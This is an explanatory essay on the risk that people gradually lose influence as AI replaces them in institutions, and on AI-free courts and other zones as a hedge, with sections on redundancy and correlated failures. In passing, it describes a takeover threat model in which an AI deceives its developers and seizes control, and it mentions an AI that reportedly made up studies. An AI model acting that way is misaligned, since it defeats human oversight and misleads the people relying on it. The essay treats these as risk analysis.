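# Keeping some institutions free of AI as a hedge against gradual disempowerment

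## How people could lose influence gradually, and what an AI-free zone is

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without a sudden seizure of power. An AI-free zone is an institution or activity from which people deliberately exclude AI, to a stated degree. Some writers on AI risk propose such zones in courts, elections and parts of science as a hedge, meaning a disadvantage that a society accepts now to limit the harm if something later goes wrong. They hope that people inside a zone could notice a loss of influence that had become hard to see from outside, and would still have the means to reverse it.

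The current version of this worry dates from a January 2025 paper that Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) later presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the worry to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). The paper describes a possible future and presents no measurements. It gives no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) notes.

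In late 2026, the strongest AI models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (described in Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The models are weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its maker, OpenAI (reported by the Chinese outlet DoNews, December 2026).

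### The argument, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why economies, states and cultures today serve human beings as well as they do. They attribute this partly to explicit control, such as voters removing governments and customers no longer buying from firms, but more to institutions' need for people. Firms need workers and buyers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs, films and faiths need audiences who will pass them on. An institution that neglects the people it needs gets less out of them, because they strike, emigrate, evade taxes, desert or stop listening. This arrangement can work even if nobody designed it or believes in it.

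People could lose influence gradually if AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for them in nearly every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Each replacement would be a small decision that brings some benefit. A manager who kept human staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than a rival who didn't, and would eventually lose the market to that rival. Competition between states would push governments in the same direction. People who resisted replacement would therefore lose their positions to people who went along with it, and the outcome would depend very little on what any one of them wanted.

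Once an institution no longer needs people, its incentives drift. Firms still pursue growth and officials still pursue revenue and order, but they no longer need healthy, educated and reasonably contented people to achieve them. The paper calls this misalignment, a word AI researchers normally apply to machines. Here it covers any system, whether an AI or an institution, that pursues different ends from those of the people it is meant to serve. Some of this misalignment already exists, and AI could make it worse by pursuing the same skewed goals more effectively. The LessWrong essay *human empowerment in an ai society* gives a familiar example. People often engage more with what enrages them than with what informs them, so a market that competes for engagement can work as designed and still leave its customers worse off.

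Explicit controls such as elections may continue after the need that supported them is gone. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, described how this might look. In his scenario, politicians come to relay advice from AI, and for a while this makes them better at their jobs. Candidates promise to keep people in charge, win, and then find that they have no workable way to slow automation. Voters try again at the next election, with the same result.

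In the final step, people who have lost influence also lose welfare. Keeping people alive and well takes land, energy and food, and institutions that don't need people have little reason to keep setting these aside. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, with cheap goods and good services, and trouble only when a growing machine economy runs short of some basic resource. Kulveit and colleagues think the end could be human extinction or something close to it. Duvenaud concedes that people might instead go on collecting a small share of a vast economy forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

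The whole argument depends on the claim that institutions served human interests in the past mainly because they needed people. Duvenaud's evidence is that liberal democracy spread at around the time of the Industrial Revolution, when countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. That is a correlation, and he describes himself as an amateur in these subjects who hopes that historians and economists will do better. If religious conviction, law or organised movements also made institutions serve human interests, then institutions that no longer needed people would serve those interests less, but would not stop entirely.

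### One case: the state

A modern state depends on its people for taxes, for service in the police and army, and for work in the legal system.

Taxes are the easiest example to put in numbers. Suppose that workers supply 80 of every 100 units of a government's revenue, through taxes on their wages and on what they buy. A policy that makes workers a tenth poorer then costs the treasury about 8 units, and someone in the finance ministry will object. Now suppose that taxes on AI companies supply 90 units and workers supply 10. The same policy costs 1 unit, so the ministry has much less reason to object, even though its officials are no crueller than before. Policies that slow the building of data centres now threaten the government's main source of revenue.

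Security forces also restrain rulers, because an order to fire on a crowd needs people willing to carry it out, and soldiers and police officers have relatives in the crowd. Rulers know this and stop somewhat short of orders their forces would refuse. Automated forces would remove that limit. Duvenaud adds that protest could become harder to tolerate just as it became easier to suppress. Governments can tolerate civil disobedience today partly because most people have to be at work. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of the population had unlimited free time to block roads, a state would have to restrict protest or collapse.

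A state governs mainly through rules, and so far it has needed people to draft them, apply them and settle disputes about them. Each of those people has some discretion. A clerk can delay, an official can leak, and a judge can interpret a harsh rule leniently. Citizens can also use the rules against the state if they or their lawyers understand them. If AI drafts, applies and interprets the law, that discretion disappears, and the law can grow too long and intricate for anyone to follow. Citizens might then need an AI system to find out what their rights are, even if they keep every right they have now.

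Kulveit and colleagues compare a state in this position to one funded by oil. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, because their governments earn most of their income from a resource and little from taxing people's work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and concludes that governments should start taxing AI early, while they still have a reason to look after the people who would benefit.

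The comparison with oil states is stronger evidence that people would lose political influence than that their living standards would fall. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little power to choose or remove their rulers. If an AI-funded state went the same way, rising living standards would not show that people still had influence. Norway, however, earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it had elections, parties and courts long before it had oil, and because its government still taxes wages. Institutions that are already strong can apparently survive a new source of government income, at least while the government still depends partly on taxing its citizens.

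In another respect, the oil comparison understates the risk. Oil money can pay soldiers, police officers and judges but cannot replace them, so the ruler of an oil state still needs the loyalty of many people. AI could weaken all three forms of dependence at once.

### Why the economy, culture and the state may not check one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in the economy, government or culture spreads to the other two, which weakens their ability to correct one another. Governments can tax and regulate companies that stop needing workers, and newspapers, churches and the public can object if governments drift from citizens' interests. But companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to lobby for rules that allow it and to pay for messages that make it seem normal, and the profits fund more lobbying. EconoTimes notes that the paper's precedent for this spread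 of economic power is the tobacco industry's influence on politics and culture. Governments could also use AI to shape what citizens read and believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against either the government or the companies.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because culture forms the values with which people govern the economy and the state. On this account, a misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, which produces poor economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The paper's evidence is the record of social media recommendation algorithms, including a claim that they shifted election results, which researchers still dispute. But the order matters to anyone designing an AI-free zone, because if culture is distorted first, a court with no computers could still fill up with judges,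 jurors and witnesses whose view of the world came from AI.

Strong enough public resistance in one system might also spread to the others through the same links. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out such opposition.

### Why it matters that there may be no crisis

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk describes a faster process than gradual disempowerment, in which an AI system with its own aims deceives its developers, waits until it is strong enough, and seizes control. The defences against this are tests for deception, limits on what a system can reach, and ways of shutting it down. All of these are designed for cases where a system misbehaves and there is a moment when someone could catch it.

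Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and legitimate managers, ministers and customers made every decision. They would usually have good reasons, and most people would be better off in the early years. Duvenaud compares the process to a monarchy in which the king begins with absolute power and ends as a figurehead. It would be hard to name the day this happened in England, where the crown and the ceremonies remain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes the possibility that people are numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but lose their effective influence.

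A plan that waits for a clear warning would therefore never start. If a government intends to bring back human judges once AI has visibly taken over the courts, it may find that no year stands out as the time to act, and that fewer people each year could do the job. An AI-free zone has to be set up beforehand and kept running in ordinary times, when it looks like a waste of money. Testing individual AI models will not solve this problem either, because the fault would lie in how thousands of institutions use the models and might not show up in any single model.

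The two dangers can also happen one after the other. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some influence, and then either developers fail to align a powerful system or a faster takeover happens. A society that had already handed its courts and army over to AI would be poorly prepared for either event.

### The four levels of exclusion

"AI-free" can mean several things, and proposals often don't specify which. The level of exclusion is how far people keep AI out of an activity, such as a teacher marking essays.

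1. A person decides, but AI may assist. The teacher asks a chatbot what it thinks of each essay and then sets the mark herself.
2. Nobody uses AI inside the institution. The teacher marks with a pen and consults no chatbot, although her pupils may have written the essays at home with one.
3. The material coming in is free of AI as well. The pupils write by hand in the classroom, about books that people wrote.
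4. The people themselves learn and stay informed without AI. The teacher learned to judge prose from reading and from older colleagues, and she does not get her news or her opinions of the set books from a chatbot.

Each level keeps the restrictions of the levels below it and adds one. Each still leaves a gap that allows contamination, meaning AI influence that enters a zone through its inputs, tools or people despite the rules. At level 2, the teacher may grade faithfully and still reward essays that a machine wrote. At level 3, she may reward a style she came to like from reading machine-written prose every evening. More than a billion people use chatbots every week, so level 4 already excludes a large part of the population in many countries, and a society cannot produce people who qualify at short notice.

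Level 1 is the cheapest, and it resembles what many workplaces now do. According to EconoTimes, an April 2026 report by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group looked at more than 20 companies and found workers spending more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The report found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. People are still present and nominally in charge in these workplaces.

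*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, gives a reason to doubt that requiring a human to make the final decision would preserve human influence. Before people compete with AI systems that act alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams produce work that reflects somewhat different values from the work of people on their own, and still win because they are faster, people will gradually lose influence even if a person signs every document. The requirement would determine who signs, but it would do little to ensure that the decision reflects that person's own judgment.

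### What a zone is for

Kulveit and colleagues discuss limiting AI in selected areas, with reservations. Whether such a limit works depends on its purpose, and an AI-free zone can serve three purposes that call for different designs.

One purpose is to keep institutions dependent on people. A state that cannot imprison anyone without the agreement of twelve citizens still needs citizens and has to keep them willing to serve. A zone with this purpose must be a required step in important decisions, and the people in it must be able to refuse. The test is what would stop if they all stayed at home. Level 1 may be enough here, as long as people have a real power to refuse.

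An AI-free zone can also provide an independent check. People working without AI examine the same questions as the AI systems and report where their answers differ. The zone can be small because checking a sample of the questions is enough, but its people and evidence must not depend on the systems being checked. This requires at least level 2, and level 3 or 4 wherever AI could have shaped the evidence or the people reading it.

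The remaining purpose is to preserve a fallback, a way to keep a function going, perhaps at a lower standard, when the usual system cannot be used or trusted. A fallback can sit idle most of the time, but it needs enough trained people, and working procedures and records that they can read without AI. Its adequacy is measured by how much of the work it could take over and how soon.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This definition helps show how the purposes fit together. Dependence on people helps prevent the loss, and a fallback preserves a way to regain influence. An independent check does neither directly, but without it nobody may realise that they need the fallback.

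A design that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another. For example, a tax office might use AI to settle 100,000 disputed returns a year and also give 1,000 of them, drawn at random, to staff who work without AI and do not see the AI's answer. This works quite well as a check. If the staff and the AI disagree on about a tenth of the sample, the office knows the disagreement rate for all its disputed returns to within roughly two percentage points, and it can read through the disagreements to see who was right. But the arrangement does almost nothing to make the office depend on its staff, because the office would go on settling disputes as before if they went on strike. It is also a very weak fallback, since the same staff, at their usual pace, would need a hundred years to clear one year's returns.

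## Whether AI-free zones answer the argument

Almost nobody has designed an AI-free zone as a defence against gradual disempowerment. The nearest proposals come from law professors worried about AI's effects on people's minds or on civic institutions, from the researchers who described gradual disempowerment, and from a contributor to the forum LessWrong. These proposals differ widely in how much AI they would exclude, and only some of them would help people notice or reverse a loss of influence.

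### What people have proposed

The mildest proposal comes from the law professor Antonio Pele, in *Is it time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces?* (2023). His "AI-free sanctuaries" are rights that people could claim in sensitive areas such as health and education, and they would not prohibit AI. People could opt out of AI for as long as they liked, without economic or social disadvantage, and have a human make the final decision about them. Public authorities would also decide which activities and groups, such as children, need protection from intrusive AI. The right to a human decision requires only level 1, where AI may assist. An office that served someone without any AI would reach level 2 for that person.

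Pele writes about protecting people's ability to think for themselves, not their control over the state. The rights he proposes could still help people keep that control if governments took the no-disadvantage clause seriously. A hospital that may not give worse care to patients who opt out of AI has to keep doctors who can work without it. If, for example, 3 percent of patients opted out, the hospital would be able to handle about 3 percent of its load without AI. But the size of this fallback would depend on how many patients happened to distrust AI, and it would shrink as they got used to the technology.

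In the January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues consider limits on AI across whole domains. They list rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may do on its own in specific areas, and restrict AI systems from owning assets or trading in markets. They also list taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors, and social norms against AI that acts too independently. These measures are meant to keep people in roles that matter. Most of the rules go no further than level 1, since a person can oversee a decision that AI has prepared.

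Level 1's particular weakness is that a system that can only talk can still gain influence. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), this happens as its user stops second-guessing it, and the system's own answers affect how quickly that occurs. A safety check before launch that showed no single answer could do much harm would miss this. A ministry that allowed AI only to advise could follow that rule for ten years and still end up with officials who approve whatever the AI recommends.

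Another argument for stricter exclusion doesn't depend on AI being misaligned. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that AI damages courts, universities and the press even when people use it as intended. People who hand skilled work to a machine lose the skill or never acquire it. Automating decisions removes chances for colleagues to object, and institutions need those objections to adapt. People who deal with machines instead of one another lose the trust and shared purpose that hold an institution together.

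Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, imagine a judge who imposes a sentence well above what the prosecutor asked for. She explains that her AI system reliably balances deterrence, rehabilitation and the other aims of punishment, though nobody can know how. The sentence might be a good one, but the defendant has been given no reasoning to contest and cannot tell whether the next person in the same position would get the same sentence.

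They ask for bright-line rules, which allow no case-by-case exceptions, and for outright bans on a few practices such as facial recognition surveillance. They consider consent forms, ethics principles and risk management too weak. They do not propose AI-free institutions, but their diagnosis supports level 2 better than level 1, because an assistant that drafts a judge's reasons erodes her skill even if she signs every page.

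The evidence for this diagnosis is mostly sociological theory and individual cases, such as an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration that reportedly made up studies. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell (2026), an online journal of legal scholarship, agrees that "compared to what?" is the obvious question. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. A court that refused every document drafted with AI would serve that person worse. Horwitz also thinks institutions were losing authority well before AI, which suggests keeping AI out would not restore it.

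In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus praised the paper but noted that its criticism is really about current approaches to AI. A future system that gave honest and complete reasons would answer the complaint about unexplained sentences, but the loss of skill would probably get worse, because people hand over more work to a better machine.

The most extreme proposal is *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a LessWrong note by a writer who signs as KH. "Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. KH asks anyone who starts such a process to make sure every living person can choose to live without AGI. KH imagines a galaxy where AGI is permanently banned and people would wake on a planet much like Earth before AGI, with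 institutions as close as possible to today's and no outside influence. Ideally, each person would make the choice as they were before AGI, so that AI could not sway it.

This goes beyond level 4 and would let people continue a human way of life, but give them no influence over the society they had left. KH doubts that anyone could make a runaway process respect the request. The note is mainly meant to make optimists about self-improving AI consider how much it would have to get right, and for how long.

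### Why limits on AI may not last

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI, including the ones they list, to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Every limit means giving up something of value, and the more people give up, the more they gain by getting round it. A company that must have a manager approve each large purchase can ask the manager to approve five hundred at a time. Limits also work poorly if only some countries adopt them, because the countries with the strongest economies might then be the ones whose people have the least influence.

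The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper and is even less hopeful about its remedies. He expects that if the law stopped AI systems from holding property, many people would agree to act as their "sock puppets", owners in name only. Human overseers might not understand the decisions they were overseeing, and they would know that they were the slowest part of the process and could lose their jobs for arguing.

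Pele reports an early case of this kind of retreat. About a dozen American cities restricted police use of facial recognition between 2019 and 2021. Many of them began to back away from the restrictions from 2022 because people thought crime was rising. This made the restrictions seem to have a greater downside, even though the privacy argument for them was as good as before.

If cost decides how long a limit lasts, the stopgap verdict applies to some zones more than others. The tax office in the earlier illustration gave 1,000 of its 100,000 disputed returns to staff working without AI. That is cheap, so nobody would gain much by abolishing it. Requiring staff to settle all 100,000 this way would take a hundred times as much work, and finance ministers would look for ways to avoid it. Independent checks can be small, so they may last. Kulveit and colleagues most want to preserve institutions'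 dependence on people, but rules that do this have to cover most of an institution's important decisions, so they cost more and are harder to keep.

Foreign competition matters less for some institutions than for others. A country that kept AI out of its factories or its army would soon fall behind other countries, but counting votes by hand delays the results without losing the country any export markets.

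An AI-free zone is also more valuable as a stopgap if a better solution is on the way. Kulveit and colleagues say that limits could be important steps towards more robust solutions, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A zone might therefore have to last much longer than its founders intended.

### A human court in a state run by AI

Even a limit that nobody evaded could fail for another reason, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. Using a healthy institution to contain an unhealthy one can put more strain on the healthy one than it can bear. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with taxes on AI companies. People would then depend on the state for their incomes, while the state would no longer depend on their work. This would solve an economic problem but give the state more power over its citizens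 just as it loses its reasons to serve them. Similarly, a state that protected people from harmful AI-made culture would gain the power to decide what they may read and watch.

A human-run court is a good test of this argument. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, AI runs most of a country's companies and government offices, while judges, clerks and jurors work without it. People who have lost their influence everywhere else can still sue. The court has 50 judges who each decide 400 cases a year, or 20,000 in all. The automated offices make 10 million decisions a year about benefits, permits and taxes, and one in a hundred leads to a lawsuit. That makes 100,000 cases, five times what the court can handle. If the judges let AI help, the court is no longer free of AI. If they turn away four in five cases, or let them wait for years, most people who sue lose the protection the court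 was supposed to give them.

The government could appoint 200 more judges, but only if it were willing to. A court depends on the institutions it restrains, because they set its budget, choose its judges and carry out its orders. Today human officials and police officers carry out those orders, and many of them would hesitate to ignore a judge. In the imagined country, the government's own software would do this work, so an order to pay someone's pension could go unfulfilled for years without any official refusing to obey it.

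Laws come from outside the court too. If AI drafted them, conscientious human judges could spend their careers applying rules that served people badly. Companies and ministries would also try to influence judicial appointments, because the court would be the last institution that could stop them. Having human judges might also reassure the public that humans were still in charge, and so weaken the pressure to fix anything else.

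The argument about shifted burdens is right about this court, but the result depends on what the court has to do. A court that orders the government to act needs the government's help, and the government can be slow to give it. If the law instead says that nobody goes to prison without a human court's consent, the government needs that consent and has to break the law openly to imprison anyone without it. An AI-free zone that can withhold consent is therefore in a stronger position than one that has to protect everyone who asks.

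A court's power also depends partly on the institutions around it. If the police, tax inspectors and prison staff are still people, a judge's refusal has some force. Several partly human institutions might protect one another better than one completely AI-free court could protect itself.

### Who would keep AI out

KH concedes in a footnote that the AI-free galaxy would contain AI. Its inhabitants would keep learning, and some might try to build AGI. Whatever enforced the ban would therefore have to stay ahead of them forever, which the note concludes would take "extremely capable AI". The same AI would have to interpret the ban. KH leaves open whether people should be allowed to add technology to their minds until the technology did most of the thinking, or to upload a mind to a computer, and assigns many such judgments to the enforcer. Even in the AI-free galaxy, then, an AI that the inhabitants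 could never overrule would decide what they were allowed to become.

Smaller zones are easier to enforce. The galaxy's enforcer must prevent a whole civilisation from inventing something, while the staff of a courtroom or a counting hall only have to keep existing devices out of a building for a few hours. They can do that with searches, paper and a locked door, so level 2 needs no AI to enforce it. At level 3, human guards must decide whether a photograph or a written statement came from a person, and they may be unable to tell. They would be tempted to buy detection software, which is itself AI and comes from a company with its own interests. Level 4 depends on what jurors read at home, which nobody could monitor across a population without automation, even if it were acceptable to try.

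Excluding AI more strictly can make a zone more dependent on it. Designers can avoid some of this dependence by using material that people can personally vouch for, such as in-person testimony, instead of trying to filter everything that arrives.

Small zones also have a problem that the galaxy does not, because they need contact with the outside. In KH, nothing from outside is meant to reach the galaxy's inhabitants, and they don't need to affect anything beyond it. People in a zone that serves as a hedge need to learn what AI is doing in the rest of society, and their findings or refusals need to change something there. Every route that lets in evidence can also let in contamination. A court also sits on a state's territory and relies on its police, so it cannot be much more secure than the state allows.

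### Whether people would resist anyway

All of this supposes that most people go along with the spread of AI. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is the main weakness of the gradual scenarios. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In them, for example, companies that profit from AI lobby for more of it, but the people who lose their jobs do not organise, strike or vote in ways that slow the process.

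Jedlička's counterexamples include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the attacks on threshing machines in the 1830s, and union action by American screenwriters in 2023 over the use of AI. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička adds that people act on what they believe about a technology as well as on what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will soon displace people could cause an upheaval before AI can displace them, and that upheaval could redirect or stop AI development. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

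The best reply is that people need leverage to resist, and they lose it once employers and rulers can use AI to replace strikers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress unrest. They also explain why countries that hold back on AI might not do so for long, since they would lose economic and military ground to the others.

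Jedlička grants much of this. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who survived it. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but they have never faced a technology that could outthink them.

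Neither side has measurements, and he treats his historical cases only as analogies. But the two views mostly concern different times, so they conflict less than they seem to. Resistance could work well while companies and governments still need people, and fail twenty years later with just as many protesters. If so, early protest is the best opportunity to create AI-free zones, because the public could use its temporary strength to obtain legal powers that outlast it.

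Conflict over AI would also lead some people to oppose an AI-free zone. Jedlička imagines an anti-AI movement facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including workers and firms that depend on the AI industry for income. If only one camp supported an AI-free court, the other would have little reason to trust the court's findings.

### Whether aligned AI would make zones unnecessary

Some critics accept that people will hand most decisions to AI but think this could turn out well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Aligned AI might govern better and even give people more effective control over what happens to them. On that view, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, and an AI-free zone would preserve bad decisions at public expense. The post also raises the possibility that societies could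 deal with gradual problems as they appeared, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond.

A related hope is that everyone could have an AI that represented them faithfully. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's essay, one commenter argues that research on corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from people, would address disempowerment quite directly. A second commenter agrees but points out that "Gradual Disempowerment", the original paper, argues otherwise. This commenter tentatively reads the paper as saying that people would lose influence even if each had a loyal AI and kept control of their own assets.

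Mowshowitz argues that competition would punish a company that insisted on a person approving each step, even if its AI was as loyal as its rivals'. People would stop making the decisions even though no AI had disobeyed an order. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that humans were never really in control, and that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replies that human choices shaped events because so much depended on human cooperation. He adds that checks and balances among people have never done much for monkeys, and he sees no reason why a balance among AI systems should protect people once those systems no longer depend on them.

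Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "aligned". An AI that does what its owner wants doesn't change the competition between owners. One that reliably served humanity as a whole would remove the problem almost by definition, but it would be hard to build and hard to know that it works.

Loyal AI could still help a great deal by warning its owners. Mowshowitz thinks that asking a well-aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment "could work", but he wouldn't want it to be the main plan, because people might take irreversible steps before they asked. They would also have to know that the AI was loyal, and if their evidence came from other AI systems, they would have no independent reason to believe it. Nobody can yet be sure that AI serves them, so an AI-free zone is worth considering, though it would be a waste of money if everyone could be sure. Human reviewers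 could test some of the AI's advice against cases they understood.

Another critic, in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, finds a complete loss of human influence less plausible than a concentration of power among a few people. This critic lists three features of the present world that make complete disempowerment less likely, but concedes that they would be hard to recover once lost. Human-run courts and elections would also be useful against a small group of powerful people, since restraining rulers has long been a purpose of both. The case for some AI-free zones therefore does not depend on accepting the whole argument about AI.

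### What must be true for a zone to help

Someone outside the zone must still be able to act on what the people inside it find. If human reviewers discover that automated tax decisions favour large companies, but no minister, judge or electorate can change the system, the reviewers have only documented the problem. A proposal should therefore specify who receives the findings, what the recipient can do about them, and whether the recipient could do it without the cooperation of the AI systems concerned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that this number doesn't show who holds the influence or which decisions they can still contest. Designers need to settle both points, since a zone might protect judges' influence while everyone else lost theirs.

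People inside an AI-free zone must also be able to reach a different answer from the AI and say so safely. They need skills of their own and some evidence that has not passed through the systems they are checking. Their jobs should not depend on agreeing quickly. Without these conditions, they could report for years that nothing was wrong and make the public more confident than it should be.

An AI-free zone has to begin early, while people have enough leverage to win it legal powers, and its burden has to stay small enough for it to survive many years in which nothing seems to go wrong. The zone may achieve nothing unless it can stop important decisions, but that power gives companies and officials a reason to attack it.

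Giving a zone a small routine task and a large reserve power could ease the conflict. For example, human judges could review a random sample of automated benefit decisions and have the right to suspend the whole system if they found too many serious errors. This would require little human work in an ordinary year. But the judges would hesitate to suspend the system if that stopped all benefits, so the power would be credible only if human staff could take over enough of the work in time.

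## When a human backup makes a system more reliable

Human judges who review a sample of automated benefit decisions repeat work that a machine has already done. Engineers call this redundancy, meaning that a system has more parts than it needs when everything works. How much the judges add depends on how often they catch the machine's mistakes, which their general accuracy doesn't predict well.

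### Duplication as a safeguard

The political scientist Martin Landau brought redundancy into the study of government with his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He begins with a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate, and Landau concludes that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant. Reformers of his day wanted to remove duplication and overlap between government agencies. Landau thought this would often be a false economy, because nobody could detect an error in an organisation that had only the minimum number of parts (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). If only AI settles tax disputes, there is no second answer to compare with the AI's.

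Jonathan Bendor developed the idea in *Parallel Systems*, a book about government agencies that do the same work side by side. In an example reprinted on fs.blog, he compares these agencies to a car with two braking circuits. Either circuit can stop the car, and the two work independently. Both features matter because a circuit that could only slow the car would not be a full backup, and two circuits that drew fluid from the same leaking tank would fail together.

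Suppose an AI system and a human reviewer both check decisions on benefit claims, and each misses 10 percent of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, a fault that gets past the AI is no more likely than any other to get past the reviewer, so together they miss only 1 percent of faults (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A third independent check with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1 percent. Two mediocre checks can therefore catch as many faults as one excellent check, which may be unaffordable or impossible to build.

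Suppose that 30 percent of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an out-of-date register that both consult. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of a component's failures that come from the shared cause. Here beta is 0.3, so 3 percent of faults get past both checks because of the register. Each check also misses 7 percent for reasons of its own. Together they miss 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5 percent of faults, three and a half times as many as independent checks would miss.

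A third check with the same weakness would miss the same 3 percent, and the total would fall only to 0.03 + 0.07³, or 3.03 percent. Adding more checks that used the register could not bring the total below 3 percent, so correcting the register would do more good than hiring another reviewer.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Every extra check can also raise a false alarm. If two checks each wrongly object to 5 percent of sound decisions, independently of each other, and either can stop a decision, the chance that a sound decision is stopped is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

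False alarms can easily outnumber the faults. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 decisions are faulty. One check would catch 90 faults and wrongly stop 495 sound decisions. Adding a second, independent check would catch nine more faults but wrongly stop about 470 more sound decisions, which somebody would have to sort out. With the shared register, the second check would catch only six or seven more faults.

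An office could instead stop a decision only when both checks object. False alarms would then fall to about 25, but the office would miss 19 percent of the faults, more than with one check, because a miss by either check would let a fault through.

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), C. F. Larry Heimann extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA, which could launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back a safe one. The risk of each error depends on both the number of offices reviewing a launch and the rule that combines their decisions. If every office must approve a launch, extra offices make an unsafe launch less likely and a needless delay more likely. If any one office can approve it, extra offices have the opposite effect.

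The designer of an AI-free zone must therefore decide which error is worse. Requiring both an AI system and a human court to agree before anyone goes to prison would protect innocent people but let more guilty ones go free. If either an AI system or a human official could grant a disability benefit, claimants would be better protected, but there would be more overpayments. A proposal that calls only for "human oversight" doesn't specify which of these errors to avoid.

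### Separate teams that made the same mistakes

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, a way of applying redundancy to software. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, the computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

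Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew they had to work independently and not discuss the experiment with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

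Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how many joint failures to expect if failures were independent. The expected number was about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), so joint failures were roughly ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

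About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The case was easy to forget. Nobody had copied the mistake, and the specification had not caused it. All the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

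The study used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Later experiments also found correlated failures, though the rates varied. Knight and Leveson concluded that duplication might add much less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

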